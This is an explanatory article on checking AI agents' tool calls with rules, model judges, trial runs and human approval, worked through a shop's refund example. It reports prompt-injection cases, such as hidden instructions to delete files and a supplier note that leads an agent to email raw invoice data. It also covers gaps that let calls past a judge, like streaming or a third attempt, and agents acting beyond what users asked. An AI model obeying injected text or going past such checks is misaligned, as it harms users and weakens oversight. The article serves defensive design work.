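Rules can be used to compare values but not to interpret what they mean. Two charges of 18.50 euros on one order may be a billing fault, or the customer may have bought the same item twice. A rule that checks for equal amounts can't distinguish the two cases. Of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on meaning in this way, usually because the harm was in the text of a message or file. A second model can be used to assess such cases, though it also makes errors.

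Rules also go out of date. If the payment service changed issue_refund from euros to cents, a limit of 50 would mean 50 cents, and nearly every refund would wait for a person. The shop would notice that quickly. A change from cents to euros would be worse, because a limit of 5,000 would then let through refunds of up to 5,000 euros. Jin and colleagues warn that tool descriptions may be incomplete, outdated or deliberately misleading, and a rule based on a faulty description will be faulty too. The developer should therefore retest the rules whenever a tool's schema changes.

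A rule for issue_refund does not cover a new tool that grants store credit. Agentao would allow calls to that tool unless another rule matched or the tool was marked as needing confirmation. Uchibeke's hook would deny them until someone wrote a policy, which is the safer default for tools that move money. A tool that runs arbitrary code is harder to cover, because a program can reach the payment service without calling issue_refund. In the Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues removed the tool for running Python from every agent and required Sapien's policies to restrict which commands the terminal could run. A shop that gives its refund agent a general code tool would have to isolate that tool from the payment service, or the 50-euro rule would cover only refunds made through issue_refund.

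## Checking a call with a second model or a trial run

A rule such as "refund only if the customer was charged twice" takes judgement to apply, because the only evidence that the second payment on order 4471 was a mistake may be the customer's earlier message in the chat.

A model judge is a language model that reads a proposed call with its context and gives a verdict. A trial run executes the call in a simulation first so that the result can be examined.

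### What a check loses without the conversation

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, calculate how much a check loses if it sees only the call. Let A be the call, H the conversation and tool results before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call follows the policy. If the check gives each call a score from 0 to 1 and the error is the squared distance from the truth, ignoring H adds at least this much error on average:

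E[ Var( p(H, A) | A ) ]

Suppose the refund call is right after half of the conversations that lead to it and wrong after the other half. A check that sees only the call can do no better than score it 0.5 every time, which gives an average squared error of 0.25, however much computation it uses. A check that also reads the conversation could reduce the error to 0.

Kang and colleagues also divided the airline policy of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench into 43 requirements. A check can verify 14 of them from the call's arguments. They labeled another 10 as needing only the result of an earlier lookup, such as the customer's membership level, so ordinary code with access to tool results could handle them. The remaining 19 are the ones that justify a model judge, because they depend on what the customer and the agent told each other, such as whether the customer agreed to the final booking.

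### PolicyGuard

PolicyGuard, the system that Kang and colleagues built, lets reads through and sends every write to a verifier. The verifier is a language model that receives the proposed call, the full policy, a checklist for that tool, and the conversation with its tool results. Another model writes the checklists from the policy in advance. For the refund, the verifier's output could look like this:

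```text
Customer identified through a lookup: MET
Charges on the order retrieved: MET
Customer confirmed ordering only once: NOT MET
VERDICT: BLOCK
MESSAGE: Order 4471 has two charges of 18.50 euros. Ask the
customer whether they placed one order or two.
```

The harness discards a blocked call and gives the agent the message. The verifier is prompted to trust only facts that tool results confirm, not the customer's claims. The checklist is advisory, so the verifier need not block a call over an unmet item that the policy doesn't require in that situation.

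The main test used 50 airline tasks, with the same model as agent and verifier. This table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed on all four attempts. The code guards come from ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns a policy into Python checks.

| Agent | No check | Code guards | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

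Nearly all the gain came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse. With PolicyGuard, all three agents got all 24 right on every attempt, up from 18, 23 and 18. On the 26 tasks that required a write, only Sonnet improved, from 13 to 15. Kang and colleagues also report gains on retail and telecom tasks, but GPT-5.4 gained only one task out of 114 in each, which could easily be chance.

The conversation was the verifier's most important input. Without the checklist, the agent succeeded in 26% of the runs that required a write. When the researchers also removed the conversation, it failed all 104. The verifier then had no record of the customer agreeing to anything. Removing the checklist lowered GPT-5.4's overall score from 58% to 48%. Removing the policy text lowered success on the write tasks from 44% to 29%, but in that test the researchers also made every unmet item trigger a block,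 which could explain some of the loss.

PolicyGuard blocked between 37% and 58% of the writes that agents attempted. Many of these blocks were useful because the agent had skipped a step and could go back to it. The paper doesn't give a true rate of false blocks, since it labels each call by its task rather than individually. In one of the clear false blocks it describes, a customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment", and the verifier blocked the call because the reply wasn't simply "yes". Gemini completed that task on one of four attempts with the verifier and on all four without it.

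In another case, the verifier wanted the agent to offer insurance again after the customer had declined it. The generated checklist was probably part of the problem. Kang and colleagues compared the checklist with the policy and found that it stated 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, omitted one and gave the wrong free baggage allowance. A developer should read such a checklist before relying on it.

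### Code first and a judge second

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a decision gate that gives the judge less to do. Before the agent runs, Claude Opus 4.6 turns the policy into three parts for each write tool: a Python function that checks facts in the tool results, a list of yes-or-no questions about the conversation, and a rule that combines the answers. For the refund, these could be:

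```text
code:   the amount appears at least twice among the order's charges
q1:     Did the customer ask for this refund?
q2:     Did the customer say they ordered only once?
allow:  code passes and q1 and q2
```

When the agent proposes a write, the code runs first. A judge called Kev-27B then answers the questions. Kev is an open-source model that returns a probability for each fixed answer instead of writing text. The gate counts an answer as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less, so an uncertain result doesn't block the write.

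If the code or the rule finds a problem, the harness discards the call and tells the agent what was wrong. The agent can revise the call, ask the customer for information or explain why it can't help. After two rejections, the harness runs the agent's next proposal without checking it. This prevents endless loops, but it is a poor choice for payments, because an agent that proposes a wrong refund three times will get it through. After the second rejection, a shop should deny the call or pass it to a person.

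On the airline tasks, the share completed on all three attempts rose for four of six agents and fell for two. The changes ranged from −4 to +10 percentage points. All eight agents tested on telecom tasks improved, by an average of 16.9 points. But the telecom version also had a check that stopped agents from giving up too early, and the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

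The paper also tested parts of the gate separately, with GPT-4.1 making one attempt at each airline task:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50% |
| Judge only | 57% |
| Code only | 68% |
| Code and judge | 72% |
| Every write sent back once, right or wrong | 50% |

Code produced most of the gain, and the judge added 4 points, or about two tasks. Just asking GPT-4.1 to look again didn't help. But sending gpt-oss-120b's calls back at random helped it as much as the full gate did, so it may have benefited from the second chance rather than the verdicts.

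The generated code at first blocked 11.3% of correct writes. This fell to 1.4% after Claude saw examples of flagged calls and repaired its code. In a separate test on 260 labelled writes, the judge caught 32 of 101 wrong calls and flagged 2 of 159 correct ones. Forty-two of the wrong calls failed none of the compiled questions, because the questions covered the company's policy and not what the customer wanted. A refund on the wrong order could pass in the same way if that order also had a duplicate charge.

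### Why a judge should see few calls

Bad calls are usually rare, so even a good judge can stop more good calls than bad ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 calls are bad, and that a judge catches 90% of bad calls and wrongly blocks 5% of good ones. These figures are illustrative. The judge stops 9 bad calls and about 50 of the 990 good ones, so only 15% of the calls it stops are bad:

(10 × 0.90) / (10 × 0.90 + 990 × 0.05) = 9 / 58.5 ≈ 15%

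If a person reviewed every stopped call, more than five out of six would turn out to be fine, which encourages approval fatigue.

Showing the judge fewer calls reduces the problem. Suppose 800 of the calls are harmless reads and all 10 bad calls are among the 200 writes. If written rules correctly deny 6 of the bad writes and clear 150 of the good ones, 44 writes are left for the judge.

| Calls the judge sees | Bad calls stopped | Good calls stopped | Share of stopped calls that are bad |
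|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| The 200 writes | 9 | 9.5 | 49% |
| The 44 writes that the rules leave open | 9.6, including 6 by the rules | 2 | 83% |

The last row is optimistic, because the rules would leave the judge the hardest cases, and it would probably do worse on them. Some reads are also dangerous. Still, the result is a good reason to run simple rules first and use the judge only for calls with serious consequences. Doing so also saves time, since a typical PolicyGuard check took 8 to 19 seconds when the verifier was the same model as the agent.

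### Google's semantic governance policies

In November 2026, Google was offering a preview of a model judge called semantic governance policies. A company writes its rules in plain English, and a language model applies them to every call the agent's model proposes. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, the judge also checks whether the call matches what the user asked for. A call must pass both checks. The judge runs outside the agent, behind a gateway that intercepts responses from the agent's model and replaces a denied call with an explanation. The judge can only allow or deny a call, so a company that wants a person to decide has to build that step itself.

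In one of Google's examples, a rule forbids automatic refunds of more than $75, so the judge would reject a refund of $89. Ordinary code can make that comparison with less computation and gives the same answer every time. Plain-language rules are more useful for conditions such as "only if the customer ordered the item once".

The check against the user's request is useful when outside text contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, describes a document with hidden instructions to delete files. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it. But like Sapien's generated policies, this check can't protect a shop from a dishonest customer.

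Google's documentation gives no error rates. A Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model, and recommends dry run mode before enforcement. In this mode, the judge evaluates calls but doesn't block them, so a company could count the legitimate calls in its own traffic that the judge would have blocked. Google Cloud's *Best practices* also advises stating exact limits and avoiding contradictory rules. The judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which the model sends piece by piece, so turning on streaming bypasses the check.

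### Anthropic's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Auto mode replaces many of these prompts with a model judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules first allow tools that can't change anything, then edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo later. The remaining calls, such as shell commands and requests to outside services, go to the judge.

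The judge works in two stages. The first answers with a single token, yes or no, and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about calls that the first has flagged. Anthropic reports these error rates:

| Test | Error measured | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Good calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Bad calls missed | 6.6% | 17% |
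| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | Bad calls missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes almost all false blocks but lets more bad calls through. The final rates are 0.4% of good calls blocked and 17% of bad calls missed. If 10 of 1,000 calls were bad, a judge with these rates would stop about 8 bad calls and 4 good ones, a much better ratio than in the illustrative example. However, the 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

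In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the judge's prompt to fix this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

When a call is denied, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the run if nobody is there. This limit is better for payments than JevAct's because repeated attempts never lead to an unchecked call.

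Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study in which auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers, while the testers caught 13.6%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the judge with synthetic cases. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

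Anthropic also reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack its models through outside text succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the judge helps, because the average success rate was only 0.09% without it. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### When the judge makes the agent's mistake

A judge may miss the errors that the agent tends to make, especially if both are the same model or if the text that misled the agent also misleads the judge. Tests on invented errors could then overstate how well the judge works. Auto mode's miss rate was higher on real actions than on generated ones, which is consistent with this concern, although the two sets also contain different kinds of action.

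PolicyGuard passed two invalid calls in the tasks where agents should refuse. The verifier accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference in one case, and that a flight existed in the other. The airline's system rejected both calls, so they did no harm, but the verifier made these errors despite being instructed to rely on tool results.

A separate review may help even when the same model does it. GPT-5.4's score rose from 46% to 50% when it rechecked its own calls with the same policy and checklist. With a second copy of GPT-5.4 as the verifier, the score reached 58%, though the difference between 50% and 58% is only four tasks. A different model may not be fully independent either. *Think Before You Act* cites a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which a decision model similar to Kev made some of the same errors as ordinary language models.

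Another approach is to limit the judge's input. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages, so that its justifications can't sway the judge, and all tool results, where hostile text usually enters. Including them made the judge worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. But without tool results, the judge can't check whether the agent took a value from one or made it up.

PolicyGuard's failure without the conversation seems to conflict with this, but Kang and colleagues had removed the customer's messages as well as the agent's. Anthropic also found that a judge given only the tool calls blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Both results suggest that a judge needs the user's words. For the refund, it also needs the list of charges, which the harness can fetch directly from the payment system. It doesn't need the agent's argument for the refund or the agent's draft,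 which code can compare with the call.

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard with misleading text in the customer's messages or in tool results. The number of refusal tasks that GPT-5.4 got right on every attempt fell from 24 to between 21 and 23, depending on the text. The verifier still helped, since the agent got only 16 to 18 without it. Misleading text doesn't affect a rule that compares the refund with the payment record.

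### Trial runs in a simulation

A trial run lets the agent see what its calls would probably do before any real tool runs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, built a simulator that needs only the tools' schemas. It handles the agent's calls as follows:

- Code checks each call against the schema, and a language model checks whether the values fit the tool's description and the task.
- A model writes a plausible response in the tool's format.
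- A model updates a short summary of the situation, such as "18.50 euros refunded on order 4471".
- When the agent has finished, a judge compares the summary with a checklist of what the user wanted.

If the attempt fails, the agent gets feedback and tries again from the same starting point, up to three times in the main tests. The model that checks values could catch the wrong refund of 1850 because the schema specifies euros, and the judge could catch it because the summary doesn't match the request.

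Neither step is fully reliable. The check on values accepted every correct argument but found only 63% to 71% of errors in meaning, depending on the model. The judge, using simulated results, correctly identified 91.3% of successful solutions and 87.5% of failed ones. When Zhang and colleagues removed the judge's feedback, GPT-4o's score on a set of multi-step tasks fell from 72.0% to 61.5%, almost the same as the 61.0% it scored without any simulation.

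On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, trial runs raised GPT-5.5's score from 75.6% to 81.1%. Its average on the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench rose less, from 85.5% to 87.9%. The extra attempts also used more tokens, about three times as many for GPT-5-mini on the airline tasks.

Gecko improves the agent's plan but doesn't control what the agent finally does. After a successful trial, the harness adds the plan to the agent's prompt, and the agent makes new calls with the real tools. Those calls may differ from the ones in the trial. If every trial fails, the agent goes ahead without a plan. A shop that wanted to check refunds with trial runs would have to hold any refund that didn't exactly match a call from a successful trial.

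A simulation can also differ from the real system. Zhang and colleagues warn that Gecko is poorly suited to tools whose behaviour depends on hidden databases, exact current conditions or specialised knowledge, and that it can't simulate tools that return images or video. If Gecko simulated the lookup for order 4471, it might generate two charges when the real order has only one. Gecko would also repeat any mistake in the schema. If the schema specified euros but the payment service expected cents, the trial would show the right refund, but the real call would pay 18.50 cents or fail.

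To reduce the first problem, the researchers ran reads on the benchmark's actual data in the τ²-bench tests and simulated only the writes. The shop could do the same by looking up the real charges and then simulating the refund. The record might still change after the trial, for example if a colleague refunds the customer, so the harness should check the charges again immediately before it issues the refund.

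## Asking a person to approve a call

Under the 50-euro rule, the refund of 1,850 euros gets the verdict "ask", which leaves the decision to a member of the shop's staff. The harness has to pause the agent, show that person the call and resume from the same point once they answer, whether that takes seconds or days. A person may know things that no rule or model has access to, for example that the payment system charged everybody twice that morning. But people are slow and lose concentration, and in experiments they approved many calls that they should have stopped.

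### Pausing and resuming a run

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how approval works in the company's software kit for building agents. The developer marks a tool as needing approval, always or only for certain arguments. When the model calls that tool, the harness records the call as pending and doesn't run it. At the end of the turn, the run pauses and returns all pending calls with their names and arguments, plus the saved state of the run. The application shows the calls to a person, adds the person's answers to the saved state and resumes the same run from that state.

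The application can store the state in a database and shut down while it waits. Because the state includes the application's own data, OpenAI advises developers to keep secrets out of it.

LangChain, a company that makes open-source software for building agents, gives the reviewer up to four possible answers:

| Answer | Effect | For the refund of 1,850 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The tool runs with the proposed arguments | The customer gets 1,850 euros |
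| Edit | The tool runs with the reviewer's arguments | The reviewer enters 18.50, and the customer gets the right refund |
| Reject | The tool doesn't run, and the model receives the reviewer's feedback | The model can propose a corrected refund |
| Respond | The tool doesn't run, and the model receives the reviewer's message as the tool's result | The model may conclude that the refund went through |

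The last answer is for tools that ask a person a question, and LangChain warns against using it to deny a write. It also advises reviewers to keep edits small, because a model given a very different call may re-evaluate its approach and run the tool again. By default, the software adds a note for the model that a reviewer replaced the call. Editing the call corrects this refund but doesn't fix the parser that wrote 1850.

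A rejection can leave it unclear whether the person is denying one action or ruling out a whole approach. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a software practitioner who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected those refusals. The researchers suggest letting people specify which kind of rejection they mean. For the shop, "wrong amount" and "no refund for this customer" should be separate answers.

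An approval should apply only to the exact tool name and arguments the reviewer saw, because the call that runs can differ from the one the reviewer approved. OpenAI's kit has an option that approves a tool for the rest of the run. A reviewer who chose it for a refund of 18.50 euros would also be approving a later refund of 1,850 euros.

### Running a call twice, or despite a rejection

A pause can cause duplicate calls if the software repeats work when it resumes. In LangGraph, the LangChain program that handles pauses, a run resumes at the beginning of the step that contained the pause. If that step emails the customer about the review or issues a voucher before pausing, it does so again when the run resumes. Developers should put writes after the pause, move them to a separate step or make them safe to repeat.

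A tool can also run twice when a reviewer answers several requests together. If one answer is invalid, the tools for the other requests may run even though those requests still appear as pending. Answering them again runs the tools again. LangChain advises checking the answers first or sending them one at a time.

Neither precaution helps if the step fails after paying the refund but before recording it. As with a network error, the payment system then has to catch the duplicate refund. For example, the harness could attach the call's id to each refund, and the payment system could reject any refund whose id it has already processed.

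The harness can also run a call that the reviewer rejected. LangChain lets developers set a condition for pausing, such as an amount above 50 euros, and checks it again when the run resumes. If the condition no longer holds, the tool runs regardless of the reviewer's answer. For example, if somebody raises the limit to 2,000 euros while a smaller refund is waiting for approval, the harness pays the refund even if the reviewer rejects it. To prevent this, the harness could save the original limit with the pending call and use that limit when the run resumes.

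Programmatic tool calling makes duplicates more likely, since one script may contain many writes. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes software that pauses a script before a call that needs approval. After the approval, the software reruns the script from the beginning but takes the results of completed calls from a log. If the fifth of 20 refunds needed approval, the script could restart without paying the first four again.

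### Late answers and changed circumstances

LangGraph waits indefinitely for a decision unless the developer adds a time limit. In Cloudflare's example for expense claims, the application sends a reminder after 4 hours, alerts a manager after 24 and stops waiting after 7 days. The developer then has to decide whether to refer the request to somebody else or reject it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers of cybersecurity agents to fail closed, which means blocking the call if a review times out. The same default suits refunds, because a customer who waits too long can complain, but the shop may never recover a wrong payment.

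A late approval can also be out of date. LangChain advises rereading prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause and before any write. The harness should recheck the charges on order 4471, as it should after a trial run. If they have changed, it should cancel the approval and ask again.

The agent's software may have changed too. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved state and keeping the old version available to finish the run. Without this, if the shop switched issue_refund from euros to cents during the wait, a refund approved as 18.50 euros could be issued as 18.50 cents.

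### What to show the reviewer

In the running example, the draft reads "18.50 euros" but the arguments contain 1850. A reviewer who sees only the draft has no reason to reject the call, so the harness should show the arguments to give the reviewer a chance to notice the error. It should take them from the structured call itself, not from the agent's description of it.

A call's exact arguments aren't always enough for a person to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and because of them the agent fills a file called report.csv with unsummarised rows from the invoices. Its next request is for permission to email that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and only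 the earlier steps reveal the problem.

The proposed solution, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows the user's original restriction at the top of the screen, followed by the file's history, the exact call and a sentence about their combined effect ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows"). A monitor that records the agent's actual calls supplies these facts, and the reviewer can open the records behind them. The display doesn't state whether the action breaks the restriction.

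The researchers compared this display with three others. They divided 80 volunteers equally among the four displays. Each volunteer judged six harmless and six unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in total.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
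| Arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The first two displays left out the user's restriction, so some unsafe requests may have been impossible to recognise. Because the third display added the restriction and the log together, it is unclear how much each helped.

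The ledger's benefit over the log is uncertain. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests in a test where half of all requests were unsafe. Real reviewers see far fewer unsafe calls and may be less suspicious. If the same rates held for 1,000 calls, 10 of them unsafe, a reviewer would stop 7 or 8 unsafe calls and about 140 safe ones. Reviewing all 1,000 at the median pace would take about nine hours.

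Hossain and colleagues tested automatic blocking on similar scenarios, letting the monitor behind the ledger stop calls without asking anyone. Without blocking, two small open models carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs. Blocking cut this to 6 and 7, but it also made each model complete four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The scenarios were artificial and the monitor had complete records, so it would probably do worse in a real company. Still, it makes sense to let a program block clear violations and to ask people about calls that are unclear.

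For the refund, a screen on the ledger's principles could look like this:

```text
Customer's message:   You charged me 18,50 euros twice for order 4471.
Charges on the order: 18.50 euros, 18.50 euros
Draft:                Refund the duplicate charge of 18.50 euros on order 4471.
Call to approve:      issue_refund, order 4471, amount 1850
Effect:               The customer has paid 37.00 euros on this order.
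                      This call would pay back 1,850.00 euros.
```

The harness can produce the last two lines from a template and the payment record, without a model. The reviewer has to trust that record. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people, though they haven't yet tested whether reviewers notice such a mistake. A clearer display can also increase false confidence, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with agent traces.

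### Rules that users write in advance

People could set general rules once instead of deciding on each call. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

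One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
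|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, users' own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. The 14.5-point difference wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through.

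The protection was weak mainly because 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", which left each decision until the agent asked. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 actions that went too far and still ran. Even for private data, where every action was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Their choice was understandable, because they couldn't know when they wrote the rule that every action would be overreach.

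But the rule writers also said yes more often, so "ask" rules alone can't explain why they did worse than the people who had to decide on everything. Overreaching calls ran more often in this group even when the automatic blocks are counted, so the difference isn't just due to the strictest people choosing "never" and seeing fewer requests. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected, but Yan's experiment can't show that. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs.

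The definition of overreach may also make the results look worse than they are. It includes phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which between 84% and 100% of people approved when asked. Many of them probably welcomed the call. Reading private messages is more worrying, and the rule writers approved it in 17 of 23 requests.

Another weakness is that Yan added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar in the original sample.

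In a working product, software would also have to match each tool to a rule. Yan built a model-based classifier for this, separate from the experiment. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered. A shop with one refund tool can avoid this problem by naming the tool in the rule.

### Approval fatigue

Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions in a session of about 11 minutes. People who work with agents all day may face hundreds, which can lead to approval fatigue, where they review requests less carefully because there are so many.

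Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything automatically, often by switching on a "YOLO mode" that removes the prompts. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

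These counts can't show how often approval fails, because nobody files a report when a prompt prevents an accident. They also come from coding agents, whose commands are much harder to read than a refund call with two arguments. Still, the larger group matters for any agent, because a clear prompt doesn't help a user who has switched prompts off.

Salerno and colleagues followed their 18 interviews with a survey of 107 software practitioners about permissions. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% approved by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This suggests people save their attention for risky requests, which is sensible as long as they can tell which requests are risky.

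The survey probably overstates how much care people take, because respondents described their own behaviour. Salerno and colleagues also cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve most calls if most were harmless. Anthropic's study of auto mode provides stronger evidence, because its paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands they saw.

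### Fewer requests and narrower grants

A system can try to reduce fatigue by asking for approval less often. The 50-euro rule already does this by letting small refunds through, and a model judge can clear more calls. Yan's results suggest that this saves effort without making people more careful. Participants with automated review saw 10 requests instead of 18 but approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. The session was too short to show whether fewer requests would keep people alert over weeks of work.

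Asking less often also requires a safe way to reuse earlier answers. An "always allow" button for a whole tool covers too much, because a user who clicks it to allow an email to a customer also allows later emails to strangers. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents Conleash, which attaches a scope to such approvals. Conleash describes each call by what the call reads, where it sends data, how sensitive the data is and what it changes. When a call needs approval, the user can allow just that call or a wider scope, such as all searches in one folder. Later calls inside the scope run without a prompt, and calls outside it prompt the user again.

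In a study, 16 participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered the whole tool. With Conleash, 41.9% of calls ran without a prompt because an earlier grant covered them. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred Conleash to the ordinary buttons. Before the study, only three said they read prompts carefully.

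Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions by six developers, and Conleash flagged 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond an earlier permission. They labelled those calls using Conleash's own definition of a boundary, so the result shows that the software applies its definition consistently, but not how many of the flagged calls were harmful. They also don't report whether people denied the bad calls that Conleash flagged. After Yan's experiment, this is the most important open question about scoped grants.

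The process is also slow, because a model has to describe each call before it can be checked against the grants. The description takes 4.69 seconds and the check takes 8.2 milliseconds. For the illustrative task of ten calls, this would add 47 seconds to the original 40. Li and colleagues expect that preparing and storing the descriptions in advance would remove most of this delay.

The shop could use scoped grants without a model because its calls are already structured. After approving several refunds, a manager could allow all refunds of up to 20 euros that match a duplicate charge. The scope has to include the amount, which isn't one of Conleash's four descriptions. Otherwise, the same grant could cover refunds of 18.50 and 1,850 euros on the same order.

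### Predicting the user's decision

Software can also try to predict what a person would decide. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an imagined assistant could share in situations such as booking travel. They then built a system that predicts a person's answers from that person's earlier choices and the choices of similar people.

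The system was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it answered only if it was confident. It needed little history from each person. Accuracy was 66.9% with no history, and choices from one to four earlier requests added 10.8 percentage points.

An accuracy of 85.1% means about 15 mistakes in every 100 decisions. The study covers only access to data, so it isn't evidence that software can predict approvals of payments or deletions. Its participants knew they were training an assistant and had a reason to choose carefully, while approvals collected at work may be much less deliberate. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval can reflect fatigue or time pressure instead of preference, and a system trained on such approvals would learn to approve what people approve when they are tired or rushed.

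Predicting a reviewer's decision is the wrong way to decide refunds. Whether the shop owes a customer 18.50 euros depends on the payment record and company policy, not on the reviewer's habits, though a habit of approving everything is a warning sign.

### Making mistakes easy to undo

If people can easily reverse a mistake, the agent doesn't need their approval beforehand. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds all of an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also saves the state after each command, so the agent can inspect what a command did and return to an earlier state. YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files, because the user can't undo the agent's reading of a secret.

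On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and needed fewer interactions with the user. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the harmful changes stayed in the separate area, where the user could still reject them. The user reviews the changes once at the end instead of many times along the way. That is probably easier, but a long list of changes can tempt people to accept everything.

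A payment can't be undone this way once it has left the shop, but the shop can delay it. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action. The shop could hold each small refund in a queue for an hour, and customers who already wait days for a bank transfer would hardly notice. The delay is useful only if a person or a program checks the queue. Ordinary code could compare each refund with the charges again and look for several refunds to one customer. A person could then scan the whole list, where a wrong amount may stand out more than in a separate prompt.
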